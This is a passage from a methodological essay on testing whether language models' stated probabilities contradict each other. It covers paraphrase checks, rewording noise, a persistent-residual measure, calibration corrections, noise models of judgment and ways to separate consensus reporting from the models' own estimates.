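The conclusion that models can't distinguish belief from fact is much less well supported. One of the Qwen 3.5 models acknowledged 33% of false beliefs without the extra instruction and 96% with it, and one sentence can hardly have taught it a new concept. Still, a gap of about 14 points remains in the table, and for "I vaguely remember" it is 27 points. The models may have sometimes ignored the instruction, or they may have a real weakness that the instruction doesn't fix. Nguyen and Salim also didn't test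 any closed models, whereas KaBLE's results include OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Both designs are flawed because the right answer is always yes. The instruction not to check facts may have helped models understand the question, or it may just have made them say yes more often. Either would raise accuracy on both true and false claims, which is what happened. Changing the position of "Yes" in the list rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found a bias towards yes in all three models tested.

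The remedy is to include questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?" Nguyen and Salim suggest something similar for future work. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2023–24) addresses the same problem in stories about people who unknowingly say something tactless. In the original test, every speaker was ignorant of the relevant fact, so a model that always assumed ignorance would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each new story, with the speaker's words suggesting ignorance in one, knowledge in another, and neither in the third.

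### Checking which question the model answered

A tester who suspects a misreading should work out what answer each reading would produce. For example, one item in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a study of whether models' probabilities fit together, gives figures for 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. The model has to estimate the probability that a battery picked at random from all 300 would keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The right answer is 60.5%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%.

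That is exactly the share of the slow-charged batteries that kept their capacity, 132 out of 196. But most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better, so they weren't typical of all 300. DeepSeek had answered about the batteries that technicians did charge slowly, but the prompt asked what would happen to any battery. It gave the correct value for every other probability the item asked for. A tester who looked only at the residual would have called this incoherence.

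Disputed subjects rarely have such exact numbers, but the tester can still write down the competing readings of a question. "Is chicken safe after ten minutes at 145°F?" might mean "Does this kill enough bacteria?" or "Should I tell home cooks to do this?" The tester can ask the model both questions directly and see which answer matches its answer to the original.

Disambiguation should settle the meaning of a question without hinting at the answer. Nguyen and Salim's most effective instruction explains that the question is about the user's stated belief, but it also forbids fact-checking, the step that usually leads to a no. Their permissive instruction gives the same explanation but allows fact-checking, and it raised accuracy on false claims by 8.5 points. A cleaner version would contain only the explanation. In the licensing example, the tester might add "By 'safer' I mean fewer injuries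 per visit, not protection from fraud". If the residual then disappears, the model's earlier answers were probably based on the fraud meaning.

### Checking that paraphrases are equivalent

To find out whether a contradiction persists when a prompt is reworded, the tester needs rewordings that mean the same thing. The 18 expressions in Nguyen and Salim's study differ in meaning, since someone who vaguely remembers something gives weaker evidence for it than someone who is certain. Their comparison still works because the right answer is yes in every case. But if the tester asks whether a claim is true, changing how the user introduces it can reasonably change the answer.

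In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) show how large the effects of wording can be. They phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and gave them to 18 models. They counted a model as accepting that London is the capital of France only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. Models accepted false claims more often after commands like "Remember that London is the capital of France" than after reports like "My brother believes the capital of France is London". People might react the same way, since a brother's opinion is weaker evidence than a plain statement. A tester who treated these sentences as paraphrases would count sensible responses to different evidence as instability.

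Someone other than the tester should check every paraphrase. Two people who don't know the hypothesis can read each pair of questions and say whether a sensible person could answer yes to one and no to the other. The tester then drops any pair that either reader flags, and reports how many were dropped on target topics and how many on control topics. If a question is political, the readers should include people on both sides of it, because one side may miss an ambiguity that is obvious to the other.

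The readers' raw agreement rate can be misleading. If two readers each approve 95% of the pairs at random, they will agree on 90.5% of the pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used to correct for guessing. Nguyen and Salim sorted 200 of the models' explanations into five categories by hand, and their labels matched the judge model's on 82.5% of them. Chance alone would have produced 20% agreement, so kappa was (0.825 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

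The tester should also give the questions to people, as Sommer and Lombrozo did with their deliberately ambiguous questions about ducks. Nguyen and Salim did not, so we can't tell from their study how many people would also take "Do I believe that?" as a request for a fact check. Some might, because it is an odd question. People may also have their own motives for answering inconsistently on sensitive topics, so the tester should ask them to explain the question in their own words too.

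### Steady scores and changing answers

A model can give different answers to even a clear question on different occasions, and its overall score may not reveal this. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, February 2026) tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using between 10 and 50 versions of each question. Most versions reordered the options or changed the examples that came before the question. On a set of medical questions called Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% right, and its score varied by less than half a point from version to version. But its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct got almost the same score but changed its answer on only 31%.

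Some researchers use the term "prompt multiplicity" when a model's answers to a question change with the version of the prompt. One of their measures is the share of questions on which at least two versions get different answers. They call this share "ambiguity", although the questions themselves may be clear. Adding versions can raise the share but cannot lower it, so target and control items need the same number of versions.

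Their other measure scores each question's self-consistency as the probability that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer. Suppose 18 of 20 versions get answer A and two get answer B. Two random picks differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, so the score is 0.82. Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable if it scores at least 0.8. If three of the 20 versions got answer B, the score would be about 0.75, and they would attribute the answer to randomness even if it was right in the original version.

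Stable answers can also be wrong. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, were stable. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct repeatedly named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement, though Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. This persistent error is an inconsistency only if the model's other answers imply that Colvin refused first.

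On TruthfulQA, the answers that did change were mostly to questions that might need clarification. Ambiguity and instability can therefore occur together, presumably because the model answers one reading of the question in one version and the other reading in the next. When answers to a question vary a lot, the tester should check the question for ambiguity before concluding that the model is inconsistent.

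Ganesh and colleagues also gave models access to Wikipedia articles. The models made fewer errors, but some of their stable errors became unstable because a reworded question often retrieved a different article. A tester who lets a model search for information should save the documents it finds and supply the same ones with every wording of the question.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. For one benchmark, Ganesh and colleagues used a program to paraphrase the questions and did not check that the meaning stayed the same. Some of the changed answers they found on that benchmark may be correct answers to altered questions.

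### Separating noise from persistent residuals

Potash's study, which appeared in October 2026, measures how much of a residual survives rewording. It uses the same rule of probability as the licensing example. One item is about an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt describes how reliable several news sources have been and what each now reports. In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful and the probability that it is careless. It also estimates the probability of closure supposing that the newspaper is careful, and again supposing that it is careless. The correct values fit together like this:

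0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measures the residual in log-odds, which turn a probability *p* into log(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

*r* = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the implied answer

This scale gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. If a model's answer is 40% when its other answers imply 30.7%, the residual is about 0.4. The 45-point residual in the licensing example becomes 1.95.

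Potash asked some items in three wordings and calculated a residual for each. Here is an invented example with two items:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Item B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

In the first wording, the two items look about equally inconsistent. Across the other wordings, item A's residual fluctuates around zero, while item B's stays near 0.4.

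The variance measures how far an item's residuals lie from their average. For item A, the squared distances are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01. They add up to 0.42, and dividing by two, one less than the number of wordings, gives 0.21. The mean of the two items' variances is the noise variance:

σ² = (0.21 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.11

Next, Potash squares each item's average residual and takes the mean, which here is (0² + 0.4²) / 2, or 0.08. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling out, but it also means that noise makes the result too large. An average of three noisy residuals still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that third and takes the square root:

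persistent residual = √(0.08 − 0.11 / 3) ≈ 0.21

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the persistent residual is zero. A noisy but coherent model should therefore score about zero, however much its answers vary.

A persistent residual can still come from two sources. The direct answers may all lean the same way, or some may be too high and others too low. Potash calls these the direction and the spread:

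(persistent residual)² = direction² + spread²

In the example, the direction is the mean of 0 and 0.4, or 0.2, which accounts for nearly all of the persistent residual. If item A's residuals were instead −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4, the persistent residual would rise to about 0.40, but the direction would be zero because the two items' mean residuals, −0.4 and 0.4, would cancel out.

### Results for seven models

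Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts, with these results in log-odds:

| Model | Mean residual, one wording | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 |
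| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 |

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, 0.26, but GLM's persistent residual is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. Potash concludes that GLM's incoherence is mostly instability, which averaging would reduce, and that much of Gemini's would remain after averaging. The two intervals overlap, so this reading is plausible, but the difference is not established. Unusually, DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual, because it was almost exactly right on most items and consistently wrong on a few, and squaring gives those few more weight.

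All seven models passed simpler checks. When they gave probabilities for every possible state of something, such as a newspaper being careful or careless, the total was typically within two percentage points of 100%. A tester who used only that check might have missed the incoherence.

Residuals were close to zero on invented problems that supplied every number. They were largest when the model had to judge a claim made up of several linked facts, using evidence described with words like "usually", with a mean of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On fault-diagnosis problems that used similar vague words but had a simpler structure, the means were 0.08 and 0.11. None of this material was sensitive, which is another reason to make the control questions as complicated as the target questions.

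In every model, answers with larger residuals also tended to be further from the truth. This is partly unavoidable, because if the direct and implied answers are far apart, at least one must be wrong. On the items with the largest residuals, Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate than its implied answers, while Haiku's were usually more accurate.

Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens per answer, about 400 and 500, while DeepSeek used 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, but even within a single model, question wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

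### Persistence without a pattern

Only a small part of each model's persistent incoherence leaned in a consistent direction, and that direction differed between models. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be too high compared with their other answers, and Gemini's too low. The rest of the incoherence also survived rewording but had no common direction, so persistence alone is not evidence of structure.

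Spread doesn't rule out structure either, because residuals with opposite signs can cancel out. If the consensus favours licensing hairdressers, a model that leans towards it will rate "licensing hairdressers makes customers safer" too high and "unlicensed hairdressers are just as safe" too low. Residuals of 0.4 and −0.4 then average zero, so even a clear case of the pattern Hanson describes looks like pure spread. Before calculating the direction, the tester has to reverse the sign of the residual for every claim that the consensus rejects, so that a positive number always means a lean towards the consensus. Potash didn't need to do this, because there is no consensus about invented textile plants. With the signs corrected, Hanson's claim predicts a clearly positive direction on policies and a smaller one on controls.

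The results come from a single-author preprint, and other researchers have had little time to replicate them. The estimates of persistence have wide intervals because they rest on 83 residuals from 57 items. The three wordings differ only in how the question begins: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that". A contradiction that persists across all three might still disappear if someone rewrote the whole question. If all three wordings lead the model to the same misreading, the method will report it as persistent incoherence, so the checks for ambiguity have to come first.

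Potash also asked each wording only once, so the "rewording noise" includes random variation between attempts. A tester can separate that variation from the effect of rewording by asking each wording several times. If a model's answers to one wording vary as much as its answers to different wordings, the wording isn't responsible. For the licensing example, asking for four probabilities in three wordings, five times each, would take 60 calls. At the prices Potash paid, that would cost about 15 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and $2.70 with Grok 4.7.

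## Ruling out ordinary miscalibration and random error

Averaging a model's answers over several wordings cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that affects every wording alike, such as stating every probability too close to 50% or too far from it. Such a bias is enough to make some of the model's answers contradict each other, so a tester has to rule it out before attributing a persistent residual to the topic.

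### Calibrated answers can be incoherent

Checking a model's calibration isn't enough to tell whether it holds structured inconsistencies, because a calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent. For example, a forecaster might answer equally many questions about two towns, one where it rains on 70% of days and another where it rains on 30%.

| | Rain | No rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 70% | 50% | 120% |
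| Second town | 30% | 50% | 80% |

The forecaster's 70% claims come true 70% of the time, and the 30% claims come true 30% of the time. The 50% claims come true on 30% of days in the first town and 70% in the second, for an average of 50%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but neither pair of answers adds up to 100%.

The opposite case is the overconfident model whose answers of 95% and 5% always add up correctly.

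In real models too, good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidences follow the rules of probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of those rules unchanged. Models that looked well calibrated still gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

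### How miscalibration can look like contradiction

Suppose a model believes that three candidates are equally likely to win an election, but halves the log-odds of every probability it states. A probability of 1/3 means odds of 1 to 2. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which gives 1 to 1.414, or a probability of 41.4%. The three stated probabilities then add up to 124%.

The model also believes that each candidate has a 2/3 chance of losing, which it states as 58.6%. This and the 41.4% it states for winning add up to 100%, so a tester who only compared each claim with its negation would find nothing wrong. Adding up the three candidates' chances of winning would give 124.2%, a large contradiction, even though the model has a single consistent opinion about the election.

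The rule used in the licensing example is vulnerable too. Suppose a model's beliefs are coherent and match the probabilities in the first column below, where "the fact" is that injuries are just as common without licences. The other columns show the probabilities it would output if it halved or doubled the log-odds.

| | Believed | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is true | 80% | 67% | 94% |
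| Licensing makes customers safer, if the fact is true | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Licensing makes customers safer, if it is false | 70% | 60% | 84% |
| Implied answer | 30% | 42% | 11% |
| Direct answer | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| Residual (points) | 0 | −3 | +5 |

Doubling the log-odds makes the model overconfident and creates a residual of 5 points in favour of licensing. This residual is in the direction Hanson predicts, even though the model has no bias towards licensing.

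### Fitting one correction on the control items

The tester can remove this kind of distortion by estimating it where nobody expects a taboo. A simple version assumes that the model multiplies all its log-odds by the same number *s*:

log-odds of the stated probability = *s* × log-odds of the believed probability

*s* is above 1 for an overconfident model and below 1 for an underconfident one. The tester estimates *s* on the control items, divides the log-odds of every answer on the target items by *s*, and recalculates the residuals.

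One way to estimate *s*, if the tester knows the right answers to the control items, is to choose the value that makes the corrected probabilities match the frequencies. But this also corrects the model's mistakes about the world, and it can make coherent answers incoherent. For example, probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% for three candidates are coherent. If such answers prove overconfident and the tester halves their log-odds, they become 67%, 25% and 25%, which add up to 117%.

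The tester can also choose *s* without knowing the right answers, by picking the value that makes the corrected control answers as coherent as possible. In the election example, that would be 0.5. The control items must then include questions with at least three possible outcomes. Otherwise, the tester could choose an enormous *s*, which moves every answer to 50% and makes the answers pass the negation check with a licensing residual of zero. The election questions rule this out because three answers of 50% add up to 150%. A convincing residual should remain under both corrections.

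If the model doubles its log-odds on the control items, the correction changes the direct answer in the original licensing example from 75% to 63% and the implied answer from 30% to 42%. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 21, so overconfidence accounts for about half of it. No correction of this form could close the gap completely, because the direct answer always stays above 50% and the implied answer below.

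The correction changes the size of every gap, so the tester should compare corrected target items with corrected control items. Some gap will probably remain in both. Potash notes that a fixed correction can't remove the persistent incoherence of recent models, because most of it varies from item to item.

Two problems can distort the estimate of *s*. First, answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so Potash set answers below 1% to 1% and answers above 99% to 99%. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers were at or beyond these limits, but the conclusions did not depend on the choice of limits. Second, the control answers need to cover the same range as the target answers, because a rule learned from answers between 30% and 70% reveals little about how to interpret an answer of 95%.

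### When the distortion differs by topic

The test assumes that the model distorts probabilities in the same way on every topic. But developers may have trained it to hedge on sensitive subjects, which would pull its answers there towards 50%. The distortion may also vary with the model's familiarity with a topic. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) starts from the observation that models are suggestible on unfamiliar topics. On such topics, a model might rate any claim too highly just because the question mentions it. If target topics are more obscure than control topics, a correction learned on the controls will leave residuals unrelated to any taboo.

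A tester who suspects this can estimate a separate *s* on half of the target items and apply it to the other half. If the residuals on the second half disappear, the model's answers on that topic fit together on a different scale. They would still show a structured inconsistency if someone had predicted where it would occur, because the model's stated probabilities conflict more there. But this would give Hanson's explanation little support, because it would not show that the model accepts the facts and rejects what follows from them.

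The separate correction must be as simple as the first one, or it could absorb a real pattern.

Another check is to add policies where the facts favour the consensus. Suppose licensing has an 80% chance of making customers safer if a certain fact is true and 30% if it is false, and the fact itself has an 80% chance of being true. A model that doubles the log-odds of every answer will now give a direct answer 5 points less favourable to licensing than its implied answer. Overconfidence therefore reverses the sign of the residual when the facts switch from opposing the consensus to favouring it, but a lean towards the consensus should not.

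### How random error can produce a pattern

Random error can shift the average of repeated attempts as well as scatter them around the right answer, so averaging does not always remove its effect. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes a model of human judgment in which error shifts the average.

In their model, a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. The person misremembers each day with probability *d*, so some dry days count as rainy and some rainy days as dry. If an event's true share of the remembered days is *P*, the average estimate is

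*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*

The first term is the rainy days remembered correctly, and the second is the dry days misremembered as rainy. The estimate is too high when rain is rare, because there are more dry days to misremember, and too low when rain is common.

Suppose *d* is 0.1, and it rains on 40% of days, of which three quarters are also cold:

| Event | True share | Average estimate |
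|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 42% |
| Rain and cold | 30% | 34% |
| Rain and not cold | 10% | 18% |
| No rain | 60% | 58% |

The estimates for rain and no rain add up to 100%. But the two kinds of rainy day add up to 52%, which is 10 points more than the estimate for rain. In general, the true shares cancel out and leave only the error terms:

average of *P*(*A*) − *P*(*A* and *B*) − *P*(*A* and not *B*) = *d* − *d* − *d* = −*d*

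If the person splits an event into *n* parts that don't overlap, their estimates for the parts will add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than their estimate for the whole. Averaging repeated answers won't remove this gap, because the errors shift the average. A tester could easily mistake the gap for a persistent conflict between beliefs.

Costello and Watts tested the model by asking students about weather in Ireland and combining their estimates in ways that should equal zero under probability theory. In their second experiment, with 66 students, the four combinations that should leave one *d* under the model averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points on a 100-point scale. The two that should leave 2*d* averaged 48.7 and 52.7, and the two in which the errors should cancel averaged −3.9 and 3.8. The same students broke the rules of probability in individual answers, rating a pair of conditions such as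 "cold and windy" as more likely than one of the two alone 46% of the time.

Costello and Watts conclude that people who show a systematic bias may still be reasoning by the rules of probability. The same caution applies to a systematic bias in a language model.

### The Bayesian sampler

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains the same pattern without assuming any misremembering. It suggests that people imagine or recall a few cases, then adjust their estimates for how few there are. If you have visited a café once and found it open, the raw frequency is 100%, but it would be rash to conclude that it never closes.

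In this model, the person draws *N* cases, finds the event in *S* of them, and adds *β* imaginary cases to each side:

estimate = (*S* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*)

With *β* = 1, the single visit to the café gives 2/3. The average estimate for an event with probability *P* is

*N* / (*N* + 2*β*) × *P* + *β* / (*N* + 2*β*)

This equals the average in the noise model if *d* = *β* / (*N* + 2*β*). For example, with eight cases and *β* = 1, *d* is 0.1, and the estimates match the weather table. Zhu and colleagues argue that the adjustment makes individual estimates more accurate but also makes them incoherent. So faulty memory and sensible caution can produce the same averages.

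The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that licensing works *if* injuries are equally common. In the noise model, a person can misremember both parts of the question, which adds error. In the sampler, a person judges a conditional probability the same way as any other. In two experiments, the sampler matched people's average judgments better.

That difference matters for the licensing residual, which uses two conditional probabilities. Putting the sampler's averages into the licensing rule, with *D* as the awkward fact and each question asked separately, gives

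average residual = *d*(1 − 2*d*) × (2*P*(*D*) − 1) × (*P*(*A* | *D*) − *P*(*A* | not *D*))

With beliefs of 80%, 20% and 70%, and *d* = 0.1, the residual is −2.4 points, in the direction opposite to the consensus. The size of the residual can't exceed 12.5 points for any value of *d*. The 45-point residual in the original example is much too large for this explanation and has the wrong sign.

The limit holds only if the pull towards 50% is equally strong for all four questions. If a model coherently believes that licensing has a 75% chance of making customers safer, but its answers to "suppose that" questions are pulled more strongly towards 50%, the implied answer will be too low and the residual will lean towards licensing. Control items should therefore use the same question forms as target items, and the model's direct answers to both should be about equally confident.

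### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were apparently the first to apply these combinations to language models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other half were about politics, technology and society, such as Britain and Greece having left the EU by 2025.

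For each pair of events, the models gave six probabilities: each event alone, both together, either one, and each without the other. They had to reply with only a number. Zhu and Griffiths asked at a temperature of 0, then five times at a temperature of 1, and combined the answers into eight expressions that would equal zero for a coherent model. The errors should cancel in two of these expressions, leave *d* in four, and leave 2*d* in the other two.

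As in people, all four models' deviations from coherence depended on how many error terms were left over. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was fully coherent. Repeated answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, which also matches the human pattern.

The pattern alone doesn't show what caused it. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 50% to everything would also produce it, because the balanced expressions would equal zero and the others would equal 50 or 100 points. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, add that several of the combinations also have the expected values in models where people average the probabilities of the parts.

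Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word resembles Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity. They present this as a conjecture, and their data fit the noise model just as well. Their results also pool all 24 pairs, so they don't show whether the models were less coherent about politics than about rain. Supporting a claim of structured inconsistency requires that comparison.

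### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have rerun all eight expressions on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies test parts of the pattern, with mixed results.

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested whether the probabilities models give to a claim and its negation add up to 100%, and whether making a claim more specific ever raises its probability. They give examples of models breaking both rules. With equal noise, individual answers may break either rule, but neither rule should fail on average.

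*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what percentages they associate with words like "likely" and "unlikely". The models' percentages for opposite words came closer to adding up to 100% than people's did. But a model can judge the meaning of these words correctly while still assigning incoherent probabilities to events.

Potash's seven models gave answers that typically added up to within two points of 100% when they covered every possible state. This is only weak evidence against noise, because most of the items had only two states. Noise has no effect on the sum of two-way answers, though it should make three-way answers add up to 100% plus *d*.

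The items built from several linked claims are more informative. If error pulls such combinations towards 50% more than it pulls single claims, models should tend to overrate unlikely combinations. On some of these items, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers above their implied answers, as this predicts, by 0.22 and 0.19 in log-odds. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were below its implied answers, by 0.32. Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market example also goes against what equal noise predicts, since the parts added up to less than the whole.

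The tester therefore shouldn't assume that a current model has the human pattern, and should instead measure *d* on the control items by averaging the expressions that leave one error term. If the model follows the pattern, (stated probability − *d*) / (1 − 2*d*) recovers the average belief. This formula is another version of the single correction, and it turns the 42% for rain back into 40%.

There is some evidence that models' internal estimates are more coherent than the ones they state. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that imposing the rules of probability on a model's internal representations yields coherent and more accurate probabilities. Because the method imposes coherence, the gain in accuracy is better evidence that the model's text loses information.

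### Wording items in both directions

A tester can also design the questions so that equal noise cancels. Suppose *A* is "licensing makes customers safer" and *B* is the awkward fact about injuries. The tester subtracts the model's probabilities for "*A* and *B*" and "*A* and not *B*" from its probability for *A*. With *d* = 0.1, noise makes the result −10 points.

The tester then replaces *A* with its negation, "licensing does not make customers safer", and repeats the calculation. Noise again gives −10. Because the consensus rejects this version, the tester reverses the sign of the result, making it +10. The two results average to zero.

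A real lean towards the consensus would remain after this averaging. If the model overrates *A* by 15 points and underrates its negation by 15, but answers the more detailed questions without that bias, the two results are +5 and −25. Reversing the sign of the second and averaging gives 15 points, which equals the lean.

Unequal noise does not cancel completely. If *d* is 0.1 for simple claims and 0.2 for combinations, and the model sincerely gives *A* a 75% chance, the average will lean towards the consensus by 5 points even if the model has no bias. Controls that use the same question forms, and on which the model is equally confident, would show the same 5-point lean.

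## Ruling out consensus reports and social pressure

The corrections for overconfidence and noise assume that a model's answer is a distorted version of its own estimate. But a model asked how likely it is that licensing makes customers safer might instead report what most experts think, repeat the most common answer in its training data, or agree with what the user seems to believe. Any of these can make its answers contradict one another, and the first two can make the contradictions lean towards the consensus, as Hanson predicts.

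### Asking for three views separately

Suppose a model estimates from the injury figures that licensing has a 30% chance of making customers safer, but has also learned that 75% of experts say licensing makes them safer. When asked about licensing, it might answer 75%, which is a consensus report. It might still give its own estimates of injury rates, because there is no well-known expert view on those to repeat. The residual is again 45 points, although the model has only one opinion about licensing.

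A tester can check for this by asking three questions in separate sessions:

1. What percentage of labour economists would say that licensing makes customers safer?
2. What percentage of the public would say so?
3. Whatever other people think, what probability do you give it?

Models can, at least sometimes, distinguish whether they agree with a statement from whether most people would. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 models both questions about each of 4,407 statements. The two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree (12 of the 21 people who rated the statement did).

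The other 90% is hard to interpret, because the popular view on matters of common sense is often also the sensible one. The tester therefore needs claims where surveys show that experts and the public disagree.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried treating a model's probability of answering yes as the percentage of an imaginary population that would agree. They used this percentage to score how widely people share each belief, and the scores correlated with those from real people at 0.43 at most. The human scores had a reliability of 0.60, so a model that accurately reported how many people agree should have come closer to 0.60.

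A model can also be wrong about what the consensus is. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), language-model agents discussed a policy that 80% of their group privately opposed, and most of the group conformed. The researchers then privately asked the dissenters how many others opposed it. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was 66.1%, GPT-4o's was 49.4% and Kimi-K2.7's was 41.7%. If training text also contains more public conformity than private dissent, models may overestimate support for official views. A tester should therefore compare the model's direct answer with its own estimate of the consensus as well as with real surveys, since a consensus report would match the model's estimate.

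The third question works only if the model follows its instructions, so an indirect question may reveal more. *Pander Score* (2026) uses language models to write 32 prompts for each claim, designed so that the tested model's recommendations, tone or caution will depend on the probability it assigns to the claim. For licensing, a tester could say that a state with 20 hairdressing injuries per 100,000 visits is about to abolish its licences, and ask how many injuries to expect next year, a number for which there is no published consensus to repeat.

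### Separating the consensus from the evidence

The tester also has to separately vary how many experts agree and how strong the evidence against them is. Here is an example with invented numbers. The "ordinary question" asks for the probability of the claim, and the "own-estimate question" includes an instruction to disregard what others think. Residuals are in points towards the consensus.

| Experts who agree | Evidence against them | Implied answer | Consensus reporting, ordinary question | Consensus reporting, own-estimate question | Hanson's claim, either question |
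|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Strong | 30% | 60 | 0 | Large |
| 90% | Weak | 60% | 30 | 0 | Smaller |
| 60% | Strong | 30% | 30 | 0 | Little or none |
| 60% | Weak | 60% | 0 | 0 | None |

With the ordinary question, both explanations predict a residual in the first two rows, larger in the first, and none in the last. The first row would produce the most striking examples, but it can't by itself distinguish a model with conflicting views from one that repeats what experts say. The own-estimate question can, because only Hanson's claim predicts that the residual will remain.

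The third row helps even with the ordinary question. A model that reports the consensus will repeat the 60%, which gives a residual of 30 points. Hanson's claim predicts little or no residual, since experts who are split put little pressure on anyone. A proponent who thinks even a slim majority exerts pressure should say so before seeing the answers.

Comparing rows with different levels of consensus is risky, though. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how much a model relies on one source while varying how many other sources agree with it. The score shrinks as agreement grows, whatever the model does, so the paper draws its main conclusions only from comparisons at the same level of consensus. The residual has a similar problem. A model that moves all the way to the consensus has a residual of 60 points in the first row and 30 in the third. Dividing each residual by the gap between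 the consensus and the implied answer gives 1 in both rows, which shows that the model deferred equally.

Some deference is also reasonable, because the consensus is itself evidence. If 90% of specialists reject your reading of a study, they may know something you don't. A coherent model would allow for this in every answer. But a model might treat "suppose that injuries are just as common without licences" as an instruction to judge from that fact alone. Its direct answer would then reflect the consensus, but its implied answer would not.

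Every prompt should therefore mention the experts' view and explain where it came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) separately varies the past reliability of sources, the quality of the current evidence, and whether several reports rest on different original records or the same one. Agreement among forty specialists is strong evidence if each ran their own study, but it adds little if they all read one small study that the model can also read. In that case, it would be hard to justify the model moving far towards their view.

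Filling all four rows with real topics is difficult because experts usually follow the evidence. For the rows where they don't, someone has to decide that a large majority of experts is wrong, and that decision may be as controversial as the policy. Invented industries avoid this problem, but no developer or rater has pressured a model about them. A tester can use invented topics to measure how much a model defers to experts in general, then use real policies to see whether it defers more there.

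### Consistent sources and an inconsistent majority

A model could also contradict itself by combining sources that are each consistent. The discursive dilemma is a well-known example from judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' yes-or-no judgments. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract (*p*), whether the defendant broke it (*q*), and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both (*p* and *q*).

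| | Valid contract | Defendant broke it | Defendant liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Kornhauser and Sager described this paradox in 1986, and Christian List and Philip Pettit were the first to analyze it mathematically, in 2002.

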